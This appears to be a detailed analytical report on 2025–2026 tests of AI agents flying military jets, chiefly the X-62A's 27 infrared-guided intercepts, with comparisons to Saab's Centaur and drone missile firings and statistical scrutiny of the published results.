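In the first flights, a script calculated where a virtual target would appear in the camera image and sent the corresponding box to the filter. The researchers then made the virtual target move, and finally flew a second model aircraft as the target.

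| Target | Attempts | Intercepts | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | 1 turned away about 70 m short |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | 2 near misses, 2 aborted |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 | 1 chase of a bird or another aircraft, 2 other failures |

The rows use slightly different standards. Against the moving virtual target, an intercept meant coming within 3 metres, and the best pass came within 0.3 metres. Against the real aircraft, the pilots took over to prevent a collision. Estimated from camera images, the distances in the three intercepts were roughly 3, 6 and 8 metres, though the interceptor probably came closer in two of them as it passed underneath. There were so few attempts that the results in either of the last two rows are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about one-fifth to four-fifths.

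The virtual targets helped locate the faults because they bypassed the camera and detection software but left the filter, the network and the aircraft in place. Five passes through a stationary point were good evidence that the network could fly the aircraft, even though the pilot switched it off just before the target in two of them. The network flew these passes despite a programming error that had made turning about twice as hard in training as in reality. The researchers found the error only after the flights.

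The detector could not have caused the two aborted attempts against the moving virtual target. The boxes were right, but the position calculated from them was wrong. The researchers think the filter produced an unreasonable range, far outside anything in the network's training, and the network then steered away. They had not recorded the filter's estimates on the flight against the stationary target, so they could not establish why the aircraft had turned away from it.

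The interceptor chased the bird or other aircraft because of a perception fault, and the human operators also mistook the object for the target when they switched the network on. Detections soon faded, but the filter kept calculating a steadily shrinking distance to the target. Six seconds into the attempt, the last detection was 3.7 seconds old, and the interceptor was still flying normally towards a target that was not there. The training had included missed detections but no false ones.

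The coasting software that kept the aircraft chasing the wrong object also helped it complete one of the successful intercepts. In that attempt, the camera lost the real target for at least 1.7 seconds, and the estimated range jumped from 12 metres to 54 before falling to 4.

These flights took place at distances of tens or hundreds of metres, close enough to measure a target's width. An IRST cannot use the same method when a jet is many kilometres away and appears as a point.

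### What is not public about the X-62A

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin have not disclosed how the X-62A obtained the range to the T-38 or how its agent guided the intercept. Lockheed Martin describes the agent's input as "classified infrared search and track feeds", and Kohler calls it live infrared sensor data. Neither says whether the agent received images, angles or finished tracks.

The pod may have calculated the range, since Lockheed Martin's 2020 product card lists "passive detection and ranging" among its features. A second aircraft with a pod could have supplied the range, or the T-38 could have transmitted its position, though neither account mentions either arrangement. The Air Force's account describes a radar only as a later addition, so if that account is complete, the range did not come from radar. The agent may also have worked mainly from angles, with the starting distance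 for each run set in advance.

If the agent received a finished track that included range, its inputs would have resembled those of the agents that fought the F-16 in 2023, but with larger errors and perhaps gaps. If it received only angles, it would also have had to fly the intercept without being given the distance to the T-38.

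## April 2026: the 27 infrared-guided intercepts

HAVE HEAT was the first campaign in which an agent on the X-62A flew against a target that the jet tracked with its own sensor. Lockheed Martin says the campaign aimed to show that the jet and its autonomy software could use real sensor data, and to check the full cycle from development and simulation to training and flight. A few successful runs are enough to show that the parts can work together, but measuring how often they fail would take far more runs than were flown in April.

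### Eight flights in one month

On each run, the Legion Pod tracked a crewed T-38, and the agent used the pod's data to fly the X-62A into what Lockheed Martin calls a "tactical intercept position". Only Lockheed Martin has reported the count of 27 intercepts in eight flights, and news reports that mention it are repeating the company's figure.

One Air Force photo caption dates a HAVE HEAT mission to 16 April, and another, from 22 April, mentions several flights supporting both HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS. The catalogue number of the 16 April photograph begins with 260422, which would normally mean 22 April 2026, so either the caption or the number may be wrong. The announcements came on 4 August, more than three months after the campaign ended, and any account that puts the intercepts in August has confused the date of the announcements with that of the flights.

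The preparation was quick, though sources differ on what took three months. Lockheed Martin says it was integrating its agents with the jet and testing them on the ground. Kohler says it was all the ground testing for both campaigns. *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, gives three months for the combined demonstrations, apparently including the flights.

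It is unclear whether any of these figures includes the time Lockheed Martin spent training the agents with Supermassive, the simulation engine from Have Remy. The company had flown agents on the same jet a few months earlier, so much of the connecting software already existed. For comparison, Search writes that teams in Air Combat Evolution could take years to train an agent, but that one group from a joint Air Force and MIT programme took a new type of neural network to live flight within six months.

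### Why recorded data would not have been enough

Lockheed Martin describes HAVE HEAT as a "closed-loop" test. Each of the agent's commands moves the jet, and the movement affects what the pod measures next. Engineers could instead have recorded the pod's data on an ordinary flight and played it to the agent on the ground. This would have shown which commands the agent would give, but the recording would not have changed in response to them.

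Suppose the pod's data reaches the agent a tenth of a second late while the jet is turning right at 5 degrees per second. If the software combines the old measurement with the jet's current heading, it places the T-38 half a degree too far to the right, or about 175 metres at a range of 20 kilometres. The agent turns too far right, and when it turns back, the error switches to the left, so the nose may swing from side to side. The fault would be easy to miss in a recording, because the agent's commands could not change the recorded flight and make the error worse.

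An agent can also lose the target through its own flying. The pod hangs under the jet, so a steep bank could put a wing or the fuselage between the sensor and the T-38. Human pilots learn to avoid this, and an agent has to learn it too, from a simulation that includes the blocked view, unless engineers write a rule to prevent it.

Lockheed Martin presents the flights as a move from simulated target data to live sensor data. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* contrasts them with earlier tests that relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. That description of the earlier tests fits Have Remy well, since its missile existed only in software. It fits the dogfights of 2023 and 2024 less well, because a real F-16 sent its position to the X-62A by data link.

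According to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*, the advance was that an aircraft under autonomous control had intercepted a physical aircraft using its own data. The article adds that the Air Force and General Atomics had already used the same pod on an MQ-20 drone for autonomous detection and tracking. The pod had therefore been used with autonomous software before, but the X-62A had never carried it while under an agent's control.

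Two years earlier, officials had expected other jets to take this step. In The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, Hefron said the six F-16s of Project VENOM, another Air Force autonomy programme, would be able to sense their surroundings. The Air Force did not announce the start of VENOM's flight tests until July 2026, three months after HAVE HEAT.

### Which gap the flights closed

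In 2025, Search listed four things missing from the X-62A's tests: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions other than air-to-air combat. HAVE HEAT clearly made progress on sensors, but it was another air-to-air test, so it did not address other missions.

Even for sensors, the progress covers only one type, in conditions that nobody has described. Search warned that an infrared sensor can lose its target when the target contrasts too little with the sky. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has reported whether this happened in the live feed or how the agent responded if it did. The weather was probably good on at least one day, since an Air Force caption reproduced by The Aviationist describes the jet basking "in the Mojave sun" before its flights on 22 April.

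In a contested environment, an enemy interferes with sensors, communications or navigation. Search's main example is the loss of GPS. The jet would then have to estimate its position from its own measured movements, with an error that might grow by 0.8 nautical miles an hour. That is about 0.4 metres per second, so a 20-second manoeuvre would add only 8 metres. The agent could still work out where the T-38 was relative to the jet. But after an hour, the jet would be almost 1.5 kilometres from where its computer placed it, and it could leave its permitted airspace without the software detecting it. Neither account of HAVE HEAT mentions jamming or the loss of GPS.

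It is harder to judge whether the T-38 cooperated. If it did not send its position to the agent, it gave less help than the F-16 had in 2023, but it could still have helped by flying straight and level at an agreed height. An enemy pilot who noticed a fighter approaching would turn, change speed or hide in cloud, possibly before the fighter had a good estimate of the range.

### Was a learned agent necessary?

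Search's own experiments show that sensor data can make learning harder. An agent trained by reinforcement learning in his Tunnel simulator sometimes reached the end when it received distances to the wall in nine directions, but it failed when it received a dense grid of distances. Adding the aircraft's own state to the sensor data made the results worse.

A very simple controller reached the end reliably. For the vertical direction, its rule was

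N = −0.002e − 0.2Δe

where N is the commanded change in load factor, e is the height above the centre of the tunnel and Δe is the change in that height since the previous step. If the jet is 100 feet too high and has just climbed another 2 feet, N is −0.6, and the nose goes down. A similar rule controlled the roll. The comparison was not an even one, since the controller knew exactly how far it was from the centre and the learning agent had to work this out from the walls. Search nevertheless drew a practical lesson from the study: use the simplest method that does the job reliably.

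Intercepts can also be flown with a simple method, proportional navigation, which steers towards a moving target. Engineers can add rules for slowing down and turning in behind it. A learned agent might do better against a target that manoeuvres, as the Dutch network did in simulation, but Lockheed Martin has not published a comparison with a conventional controller from the same 27 starting positions. The flights are evidence that a learned agent can fly intercepts with live infrared data, but not that it flies them better than ordinary guidance software.

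### Who locked on to the T-38?

An infrared sensor normally starts by searching an area of sky, where it may find several warm spots. It locks on by selecting one of them and continuing to follow it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, Kohler, speaking for the test wing at Edwards, said the main advance over 2024 was that the AI locked on to the targets as well as flying the aircraft. In the earlier tests, he said, human operators locked on while the AI flew.

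Lockheed Martin instead says that the X-62A used the pod to track the T-38 and fed the data to the agent, which flew the jet. The two accounts are compatible if Kohler used "AI" to mean all the software on board. The pod has its own processor, which could have found and followed the T-38 before the agent received any data.

Alternatively, the learned agent may have chosen the spot and commanded the pod to follow it. In that case, the agent did part of a sensor operator's job as well as a pilot's, and it chose the correct target in each intercept. Lieutenant Colonel Joshua Strafaccia, the school's dean of faculty for research, described HAVE HEAT as an expansion "towards" AI-driven control of multiple sensors, according to Kohler. That description does not specify how much control the agent had over the sensor in April.

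Locking on involves little choice when the T-38 is the only aircraft nearby. With several aircraft in view, it would matter more whether the pod or the agent chooses the target. If the pod chooses, engineers can test its selection rules separately from the agent. If the agent chooses, its training has to include wrong targets, or it may chase a bird, as the Dutch interceptor did.

Kohler's description of 2024 is hard to reconcile with the data link, which gave the agents the F-16's position, so nobody had to lock a sensor on to it. Kohler may have meant that a person chose which aircraft the agent would fight, or the article may have shortened the explanation.

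### What the number does not include

Lockheed Martin writes that the agent flew "successful air intercepts" and that the jet "executed 27 AI-controlled intercepts". The company has not given the number of attempts, so these statements do not establish that all of them succeeded. The 27 could be the successes from a larger number of attempts, such as 35, or a count of all the runs, including failed ones.

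The company has not defined success either. A "tactical intercept position" might mean a small area behind the T-38 that the jet had to hold for ten seconds, or any position within missile range with the nose pointing roughly at the target. An agent that passed the looser test on every run could still fail the stricter one on most runs.

The difficulty also depends on the starting positions. If the T-38 starts 20 kilometres away and flies at 200 metres per second while the X-62A flies at 250, the jets meet after about 44 seconds when they begin head-on. If the X-62A begins directly behind, it needs 400 seconds, which gives the agent nine times as long to correct its course, with the T-38's hot exhaust in view. Twenty-seven approaches from behind would be a much easier test than 27 from a mixture of directions. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has published the starting geometry,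 the T-38's manoeuvres, or how often the crew or the safety system took control away from the agent.

It is also unclear how many agents flew. Lockheed Martin mentions "an AI agent" in describing the intercepts, but Ron Fehlen, who runs Skunk Works, referred to "our autonomous agents".

Fehlen said the infrared data was classified, which explains some of this secrecy. The distance at which the agent started an intercept could reveal how far away the pod can detect a jet, but the number of attempts would reveal much less about the sensor.

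### What 27 successes can rule out

Fehlen said the flights demonstrated that the AI could "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. To see how far the number supports "reliably", suppose that the agent made exactly 27 attempts, that all of them succeeded, and that each was an independent trial under the same conditions. If the agent fails with probability p, the chance of 27 successes in a row is

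(1 − p)²⁷

An agent that fails one time in 20 would still have a 25 per cent chance of a perfect record. One that fails one time in ten would have a chance of about 6 per cent. The usual 95 per cent limit is the failure rate at which a perfect record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/27) = 0.105

So even on these favourable assumptions, the agent could fail up to 10.5 per cent of the time.

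The intercepts were probably not independent, because runs on the same flight shared the weather, the pod, the software version and perhaps the T-38 crew. A slightly misaligned pod, for example, would have impaired every run that day. In the extreme case, all the runs on a flight succeed or fail together, which leaves only eight trials and raises the limit to 31 per cent.

For cases in between, statisticians often estimate an effective number of trials,

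n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of runs, m is the average number per flight, and ρ measures how closely the results on one flight are linked. Here n is 27 and m is 27/8. With ρ at 0, the formula gives 27 trials, and with ρ at 1 it gives 8. The table includes a value halfway between, along with a case in which the agent failed three times and Lockheed Martin left those attempts out of its count.

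| Assumption | Trials | Failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every intercept is independent | 27 | 0 | 10.5% |
| Runs on a flight are partly linked (ρ = 0.5) | about 12 | 0 | about 22% |
| Each flight counts as one trial | 8 | 0 | 31% |
| Three failed attempts were left out, all runs independent | 30 | 3 | about 24% |

These are upper limits on the agent's failure rate, which may have been much lower. 27 good runs would be strong evidence that the agent fails less than half the time. The limits also apply only to the conditions the crews flew, so even a thousand successes against a T-38 in clear air would not show how well the agent performs in cloud.

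These limits could not meet aviation's standards. Search cites guidance from the Air Force Test Center that treats one in ten as a high likelihood of a risk, one in 10,000 as medium and one in 10 million as negligible. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten with 95 per cent confidence takes 29 successes in a row, two more than Lockheed Martin reported. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 successes in a row, which would require more than 90 years of continuous testing at the pace of April 2026.

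The Test Center's categories describe hazards, though, and a count of successful intercepts doesn't measure safety very well. An agent could pass dangerously close to the T-38 before reaching the right position, while a failed intercept might just leave the jet too far away, with no risk to anyone, and the crew would try again.

The test team could learn much more from the flights than the public can from the count. Suppose an intercept counted as a success if the jet came within 500 metres of its intended position. If all 27 errors were between 20 and 80 metres, a miss under the same conditions would look very unlikely. If several were above 450 metres, the agent would have had some luck, but the total would be the same. Comparing each flown path with the simulator's predicted path would be even more useful, since the aim was to check whether the whole cycle from simulation to flight works.

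### HAVE HOLIDAYS

The Test Pilot School used the same jet in April for HAVE HOLIDAYS, a test of new components for the aircraft. According to Kohler, the team added a third-party agent, stricter safety rules, and chips for processing sensor data to the jet's Enterprise Open Mission System Architecture computer. "Open" means the computer has published connections, so a company can supply one piece of software without access to everyone else's.

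A caption from 29 April names the crew of one HAVE HOLIDAYS mission as Lieutenant Colonel Philip Downing, who had also flown in HAVE HEAT, and Wei Lee, a senior flight test engineer. Flying the two campaigns in parallel saved time but required one jet to switch between different sets of experimental software within a month. The Air Force has not published the number of HAVE HOLIDAYS flights or any results from them.

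Kohler calls the new agent "non-prime", meaning that a company other than the main contractor developed it, but does not name the developer or describe what the agent did in the air. Agents from several companies had already flown on the jet in Air Combat Evolution, but the school was interested in how easily it could add an outside agent to the new computer. A test aircraft is more useful if a university or a small company can bring its software to Edwards and fly it without first partnering with Lockheed Martin.

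The safety rules are meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. A user might, for example, set a minimum altitude for one flight and a higher one for the next. This would make the rules more flexible than the jet's older safety trips, which have protected it from structural damage and loss of control for decades. Kohler does not link the rules to Guardrails, the software that Singletary and colleagues flew on the jet in 2024, and the two could work quite differently.

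DefenseScoop reports that the team integrated the outside agent to evaluate the safety rules. If so, the team tested the rules against an AI agent's commands in April, which Guardrails had not done in its published flights. But Kohler lists the agent and the rules as separate items and never says that the agent was used to test the rules. The team may instead have tested them with a human pilot or with a simple program written to fly towards the limits.

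Kohler says the chips are for "advanced sensor exploitation". An agent that receives a finished track needs only a few numbers at a time, but one that works with images or radar echoes may have to process millions a second. HAVE HOLIDAYS was partly practice for that work. Kohler describes it as a way to reduce the technical risk of the next upgrade and prepare for more frequent flights afterwards.

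### The Mission Systems Upgrade

HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS took place partway through the Mission Systems Upgrade (MSU), which is giving the X-62A more of a combat aircraft's equipment. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center is paying for the upgrade. Defense News' *Radar, other upgrades planned for experimental US Air Force AI fighter* (2025) dates the announcement to 18 December 2025. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy* gives the purpose as testing how combat systems work together and how the jet collaborates with other airborne agents.

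The Air Force had asked companies about a possible radar in August 2024 and held an industry day on the upgrade in May 2025, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA to Receive Raytheon’s PhantomStrike Radar* (2025). Raytheon (2025) announced a contract to supply its PhantomStrike radar on 19 December 2025.

PhantomStrike is an active electronically scanned array, or AESA. Its antenna consists of many small transmitting and receiving elements, and the radar steers its beam by changing the timing of their signals instead of turning the antenna. To point the beam at an angle θ from straight ahead, each element's signal must differ from its neighbour's by a phase of

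2πd sin θ / λ

where d is the distance between elements and λ is the wavelength. If the elements are half a wavelength apart, a beam 30 degrees to one side needs a phase difference of a quarter of a cycle. The radar can make this change electronically in a tiny fraction of a second, so it can look at one target, check another part of the sky and return to the first almost at once.

A radar would also let the agent measure range directly. The signal travels to the target and back at the speed of light, so an echo from 20 kilometres returns after about 133 microseconds. If the radar times the echo to within a tenth of a microsecond, the range is accurate to 15 metres. An infrared sensor that estimates range by moving sideways is likely to be far less accurate.

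The radar can measure range, and the Legion Pod can measure direction precisely without revealing the jet, so the two sensors would complement each other. Military & Aerospace Electronics expects researchers to use them together to study how software can combine their data. An agent would then face a new kind of decision. It could use the radar briefly to measure the range and then follow the target in infrared, but even a short transmission might alert the other pilot.

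### A radar that an agent can control

The Air Force wanted a radar that both the crew and the jet's software could use. Its *Request for Information (RFI)/ Sources Sought Synopsis (SSS)* describes an "autonomy enclave", a part of the jet's computing system where machine learning would process the raw radar data and control the sensors directly. The radar therefore had to make its raw data available to other computers and accept commands over an ordinary Ethernet connection. The Air Force also wanted to try combinations of radar modes that a human could not use.

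A radar mode is partly a choice of how often to send pulses. If the radar sends f pulses a second, it can assign an echo to the correct pulse only when the target is closer than

c / (2f)

where c is the speed of light. At 10,000 pulses a second, the limit is 15 kilometres. An echo from 20 kilometres arrives after the next pulse has left, so the target seems to be 5 kilometres away. Search lists this ambiguity among the problems that agents will meet when they use real sensors.

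One remedy is to change the pulse rate. At 12,000 pulses a second, the limit is 12.5 kilometres, and the same target seems to be 7.5 kilometres away. The first reading could mean 5, 20 or 35 kilometres, and the second could mean 7.5, 20 or 32.5. Only 20 appears in both lists. Existing radars switch rates this way using rules set by their designers. A learned system could adjust the pulses and beam direction to suit the situation, for example by spending more time on a target that has just begun to turn.

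Giving the agent more freedom would make its mistakes harder to trace. When a pod supplies a finished track, engineers can compare it with a recording of the T-38's true position. If the track was right and the jet went the wrong way, the error came from the agent. If one network turns raw echoes into flight commands, engineers may have no track to check. The school could limit this problem by adding the stages one at a time, as it did when it started with a data link in 2023.

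The other requirements were mostly about fitting the radar into an old jet. It had to suit a Block 30 F-16, start within two minutes, use only air cooling and weigh less than 200 pounds. PhantomStrike weighs about 150. The War Zone's *New Radar Sought To Help X-62A Test Jet Take Next Leap* explains that the cooling requirement ruled out the AN/APG-83, the new radar in many operational F-16s, because it uses liquid cooling.

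Raytheon designed the radar for drones, light attack aircraft and helicopters, and puts its price at nearly half that of a typical fire-control radar. Its small size and price make it a plausible choice for the uncrewed aircraft whose software the X-62A is helping to develop. The radar is already in production. Kadidal reports in *Raytheon starts deliveries of PhantomStrike radar for FA-50s* that the company announced its first delivery for South Korea's FA-50 light attack jet in October 2025, under a contract for 100 radars.

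The Air Force also required a mode that it could operate without classified information. This could make it easier for universities and small companies to work with the radar's data, and for researchers to publish their results.

The Aviationist expects the radar to let testers see whether agents can identify possible threats, and how they manoeuvre and respond with simulated missiles. Identifying threats would be a considerable step beyond the April intercepts, in which the target was presumably known before take-off. The War Zone cautions that a modern radar would not be enough for close combat, because it still covers only the area ahead of the nose. The jet would also need more sensors around its body, or data from other aircraft.

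### The schedule into 2027

The next phase also includes more computing power and modern data links. Lockheed Martin refers to a "mesh network", in which aircraft relay data for one another. A second aircraft could help the X-62A triangulate a target. This would bring back some of the dependence on outside data that HAVE HEAT reduced, but the data would come from friendly aircraft and the target would not have to cooperate.

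Installation of the PhantomStrike radar had begun by August 2026. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he expected the installation, ground tests and a few limited flights to be finished by the end of the year, with more elaborate tests to follow in early 2027. As of early December, the Air Force does not appear to have announced a flight with the radar.

The school and the Test Resource Management Center planned the first X-62 Research Symposium for 11 to 13 August, a week after they disclosed the intercepts. Kohler invited anyone interested in attending to contact the school's research division. The meeting does not seem to have produced a public account of the April results.

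## 2025 and 2026: AI-flown combat aircraft elsewhere

Ten months before the 27 intercepts, Centaur, an AI agent made by the German defence company Helsing, flew a Saab Gripen E in Sweden against a real, crewed opponent using data from the fighter's own sensors. Later in 2025, uncrewed jets in Turkey and Australia hit target drones with air-to-air missiles. The X-62A has never fired an air-to-air missile, but a drone can fire one without a learned agent on board, so those shots are a different kind of achievement.

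### Centaur against a Gripen D

Saab (2025) announced three flights of a Gripen E with the AI agent Centaur, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June. According to Helsing (2025), they took place over the Baltic Sea, and a pilot aboard switched the agent on and could take back control at any time. On the third flight, Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E against a real Gripen D in a series of engagements beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. The weapons were simulated (TWZ, *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, 2025).

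At these distances, the timing of a shot matters more than tight turning. Suppose a missile averages 900 metres per second and the shooter launches it at a jet 80 kilometres away. If the target keeps approaching at 300 metres per second, the missile reaches it after flying 60 kilometres. If the target reverses course at launch, the missile must fly 120 kilometres to catch it, which may be farther than it can go. An early shot is therefore easy to escape, but waiting for a better one brings the shooter within range of the other jet's missiles.

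The team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angles at which the jets approached each other. Lockheed Martin has disclosed less about the starting positions in HAVE HEAT.

Saab used sensor data to track the Gripen D, and Helsing says the agent's input came from the Gripen E's onboard sensors. Neither company names the sensor. The Gripen E carries a radar and an infrared search and track system, so Centaur may have used either or both. An airborne early-warning aircraft also supplied both jets with targeting data. In some runs, the team switched off the command-and-control data to test how Centaur performed without it. Saab did not specify whether this included the early-warning aircraft's tracks. If it did, Centaur had only the Gripen E's own sensors left.

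Helsing trained Centaur by self-play against earlier versions of the agent. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, told reporters that the agent had flown the equivalent of about 50 "pilot years" in a few hours. That could mean about 438,000 hours if the years are continuous flight, or 10,000 hours if they are those of a pilot who flies 200 hours a year.

Neither company's announcement gives the number of engagements, the results, or how often the pilot took over. Helsing says Centaur has "human-level capabilities", and Marcus Wandt, the Saab test pilot who flew with it, thought it was "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. Wandt's opinion is informed, but as Saab's chief innovation officer he also has an interest in the project's success.

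Saab and Helsing went from defining the scenario to flying it in less than six months, including training. Lockheed Martin's three months for HAVE HEAT covered integration and ground tests on a jet that had already carried its agents, so the two figures don't show which team worked faster.

Saab also stresses that it did not need an experimental aircraft, an apparent reference to the X-62A. The Gripen E separates its mission software from its flight control software, so engineers can change an agent without touching the flight controls. The X-62A gets similar protection from its original flight control computer and its safety trips. The difference between the two aircraft is also smaller than it sounds, because AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) describes the jet that carried Centaur as a trials aircraft, although it is of a type that air forces fly.

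Helsing plans to put Centaur on its own drone, the CA-1 Europa. In September 2026 the company reported that Centaur had outwitted human pilots several times while flying the CA-1 in simulated fights, according to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026). The first real flight is due in 2027.

### Saab's own agents

In November 2026, Saab disclosed that the Gripen E had also been flying with Saab's own AI agents. *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) dates the first of those flights to 2025. AIN reports around two years of testing, which would put the start in late 2024, before Centaur's first flight.

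One of the agents flew the jet in combat scenarios beyond visual range, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. AIN lists other tasks, including area denial and battle damage assessment (judging what an attack has destroyed). Saab uses several AI techniques across this family of agents, so some of them may not use reinforcement learning.

Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists in October that the agents were ready for operational use. He said the remaining obstacle was how quickly the Swedish air force and its procurement agency could absorb them, and that this might take "months, or single digits of years". Saab sells the aircraft, and an agent's readiness is hard to judge without knowing its success rate.

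According to Nilsson, Saab's earlier computers could produce 1,200 hours of simulated flight in one hour, and a new one in Linköping, with 1,152 Nvidia graphics processors, can produce a billion. A million simulated hours therefore took about five weeks on the earlier computers and takes less than four seconds on the new one. The earlier rate is consistent with Halldale's report that the agents accumulate "millions" of hours.

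Each processor would have to simulate about 870,000 hours of flight every hour. A simple model of an aircraft's motion might run that fast. Nilsson calls the simulations high-fidelity, but a detailed model of a radar or an infrared sensor would probably be much slower, so the billion-hour figure may apply only to the simplest kind of training.

### Drones that fired missiles

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that "military AI" covers such different systems that a criticism of one may not apply to another. They want writers to name the exact system instead. Reports of achievements should be just as specific, because a drone's successful missile shot may not have involved machine learning.

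Engineers can write rules for every step of a drone's missile attack on another aircraft, including the manoeuvres. An operator can send the drone to a position, and a conventional autopilot will fly it there. A radar finds the target and follows it with a tracking filter. A fire-control computer calculates from the two aircraft's speeds and positions whether the missile can reach the target. The operator approves the shot, and the missile steers itself. A rule could make the drone turn after firing until the target is 50 degrees off its nose, which slows the approach while keeping the target in the radar's view. A learned agent might make the same turn, but it would do so because similar turns had earned rewards in training.

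Turkey's Kizilelma, an uncrewed jet built by Baykar, flew two air-combat tests in November 2025. Baykar's *HISTORIC TRIAL FOR BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA* (2025) describes the first, announced on 19 November, in which the jet locked its radar on to a crewed F-16 and took a simulated missile shot. On 29 November, off the Black Sea coast near Sinop, it fired a Turkish-made Gökdoğan missile and hit a jet-powered target drone.

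TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* said it was unclear from the first statements whether the Kizilelma had found the drone with its radar or its electro-optical sensor, which can also search in infrared. Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) and Janes both say it used its radar. Janes also identifies the aircraft as the fifth prototype.

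The shot is good evidence that an uncrewed jet can track a fast target with its own radar and hit it. But Baykar's announcement doesn't mention AI or a learned agent, or explain who or what gave the command to fire.

Australia's test came a few days later and depended more on crewed aircraft. Boeing (2025) announced on 9 December that its MQ-28 Ghost Bat had destroyed a target drone at the Woomera range in South Australia with an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile. An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, controlled the MQ-28 and, according to Air Data News, held the authority to engage. A crewed F/A-18F fighter supplied the targeting data, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025).

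Boeing calls this the first air-to-air engagement with an AIM-120 by an "autonomous" aircraft. The claim is compatible with Baykar's because the Kizilelma had used a different missile ten days before the announcement. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) more cautiously calls the MQ-28 "one of the first" aircraft of its kind to hit an aerial target with a live weapon. People and another aircraft did much of the work of finding the target and deciding to shoot, so "autonomous" cannot mean that the MQ-28 did both without help. The MQ-28 may well have flown itself between instructions, but that doesn't establish that its software had learned to fly through trial and error.

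In July 2026, an American drone, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an AIM-120 missile for the first time. The YFQ-44A is a prototype for the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters and take direction from them. The drone fired a real missile at a digital target, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). The flight took place on 10 July, according to a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). TWZ quotes an account that the drone fired "as instructed", and Air Force Materiel Command stresses that people kept oversight of the weapon's release.

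| Flight | Crew aboard | Target | Source of target data | Role of AI or other software | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, April 2026 | Two | Crewed T-38 | Own infrared pod; source of range not public | Learned agent flew the intercept | None |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 3 June 2025 | Pilot | Crewed Gripen D | Own sensors, plus early-warning aircraft | Learned agent flew the jet and cued the shot | Simulated |
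| Kizilelma, announced 19 November 2025 | None | Crewed F-16 | Own radar | Learned control not established | Simulated |
| Kizilelma, 29 November 2025 | None | Jet-powered drone | Own radar | Learned control not established | Real missile, hit |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | None | Jet-powered drone | Crewed F/A-18F | Learned control not established; human held authority to engage | Real missile, hit |
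| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | None | Digital | Not established | Learned control not established; fired on instruction | Real missile, no physical target |

### What was new in April 2026

Kohler correctly described the intercepts to Air & Space Forces Magazine as a first for the X-62A. After Centaur's flight of June 2025, it would be hard to defend a wider claim that no AI agent had flown a fighter against a real aircraft using the fighter's own sensors. An early-warning aircraft had helped Centaur, but Saab also tested the agent with command-and-control data switched off.

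The X-62A has a stronger claim to being first in its use of infrared. HAVE HEAT appears to be the first announced campaign in which a learned agent flew a full-size fighter through intercepts with an infrared sensor as its stated source of target data. This is uncertain because the Gripen E also has an infrared sensor. If Saab combined infrared and radar data to track the Gripen D, the X-62A would be first only in using infrared without radar.

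Lockheed Martin published a count of its intercepts, which Saab and Helsing did not do in their 2025 announcements. Despite the doubts about what Lockheed Martin counted, 27 runs are better evidence of repeatability than a series of unspecified length. But Centaur had a larger part in the fight because it advised the pilot when to shoot, while Lockheed Martin describes only flying to an intercept position.

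The X-62A's clearest first came earlier, when it flew dogfights with a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Centaur's flights were at longer range, and Saab said in 2025 that it could later extend the agent to close combat.

No flight in the table is known to have combined a learned agent, an uncrewed aircraft, its own sensors and a live missile. The combination may be less reliable than its parts. If finding the target, flying to a firing position, launching the missile and guiding it to the target each succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and failures were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 81 per cent of the time. The stages can also interfere with one another, for example if the agent turns the aircraft so that its sensor can no longer detect the target.

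### Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme continues the air combat work of Air Combat Evolution. It aims to develop agents for fights beyond visual range between several aircraft, and DARPA planned to test them first on crewed F-16s. HAVE HEAT involved one X-62A and one target, and neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force has mentioned any simulated missile shots, so it covered only a small part of this problem.

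Agents have more decisions to make when more aircraft are involved. If four fighters face four opponents and each fighter has one missile, there are 256 ways to assign the missiles, and only 24 of them send exactly one to each opponent. The agents must also agree on an assignment while their communication links are unreliable and each aircraft's sensors detect different things. An agent that excels at one-on-one intercepts may waste its missile on a target that another aircraft has already fired at.

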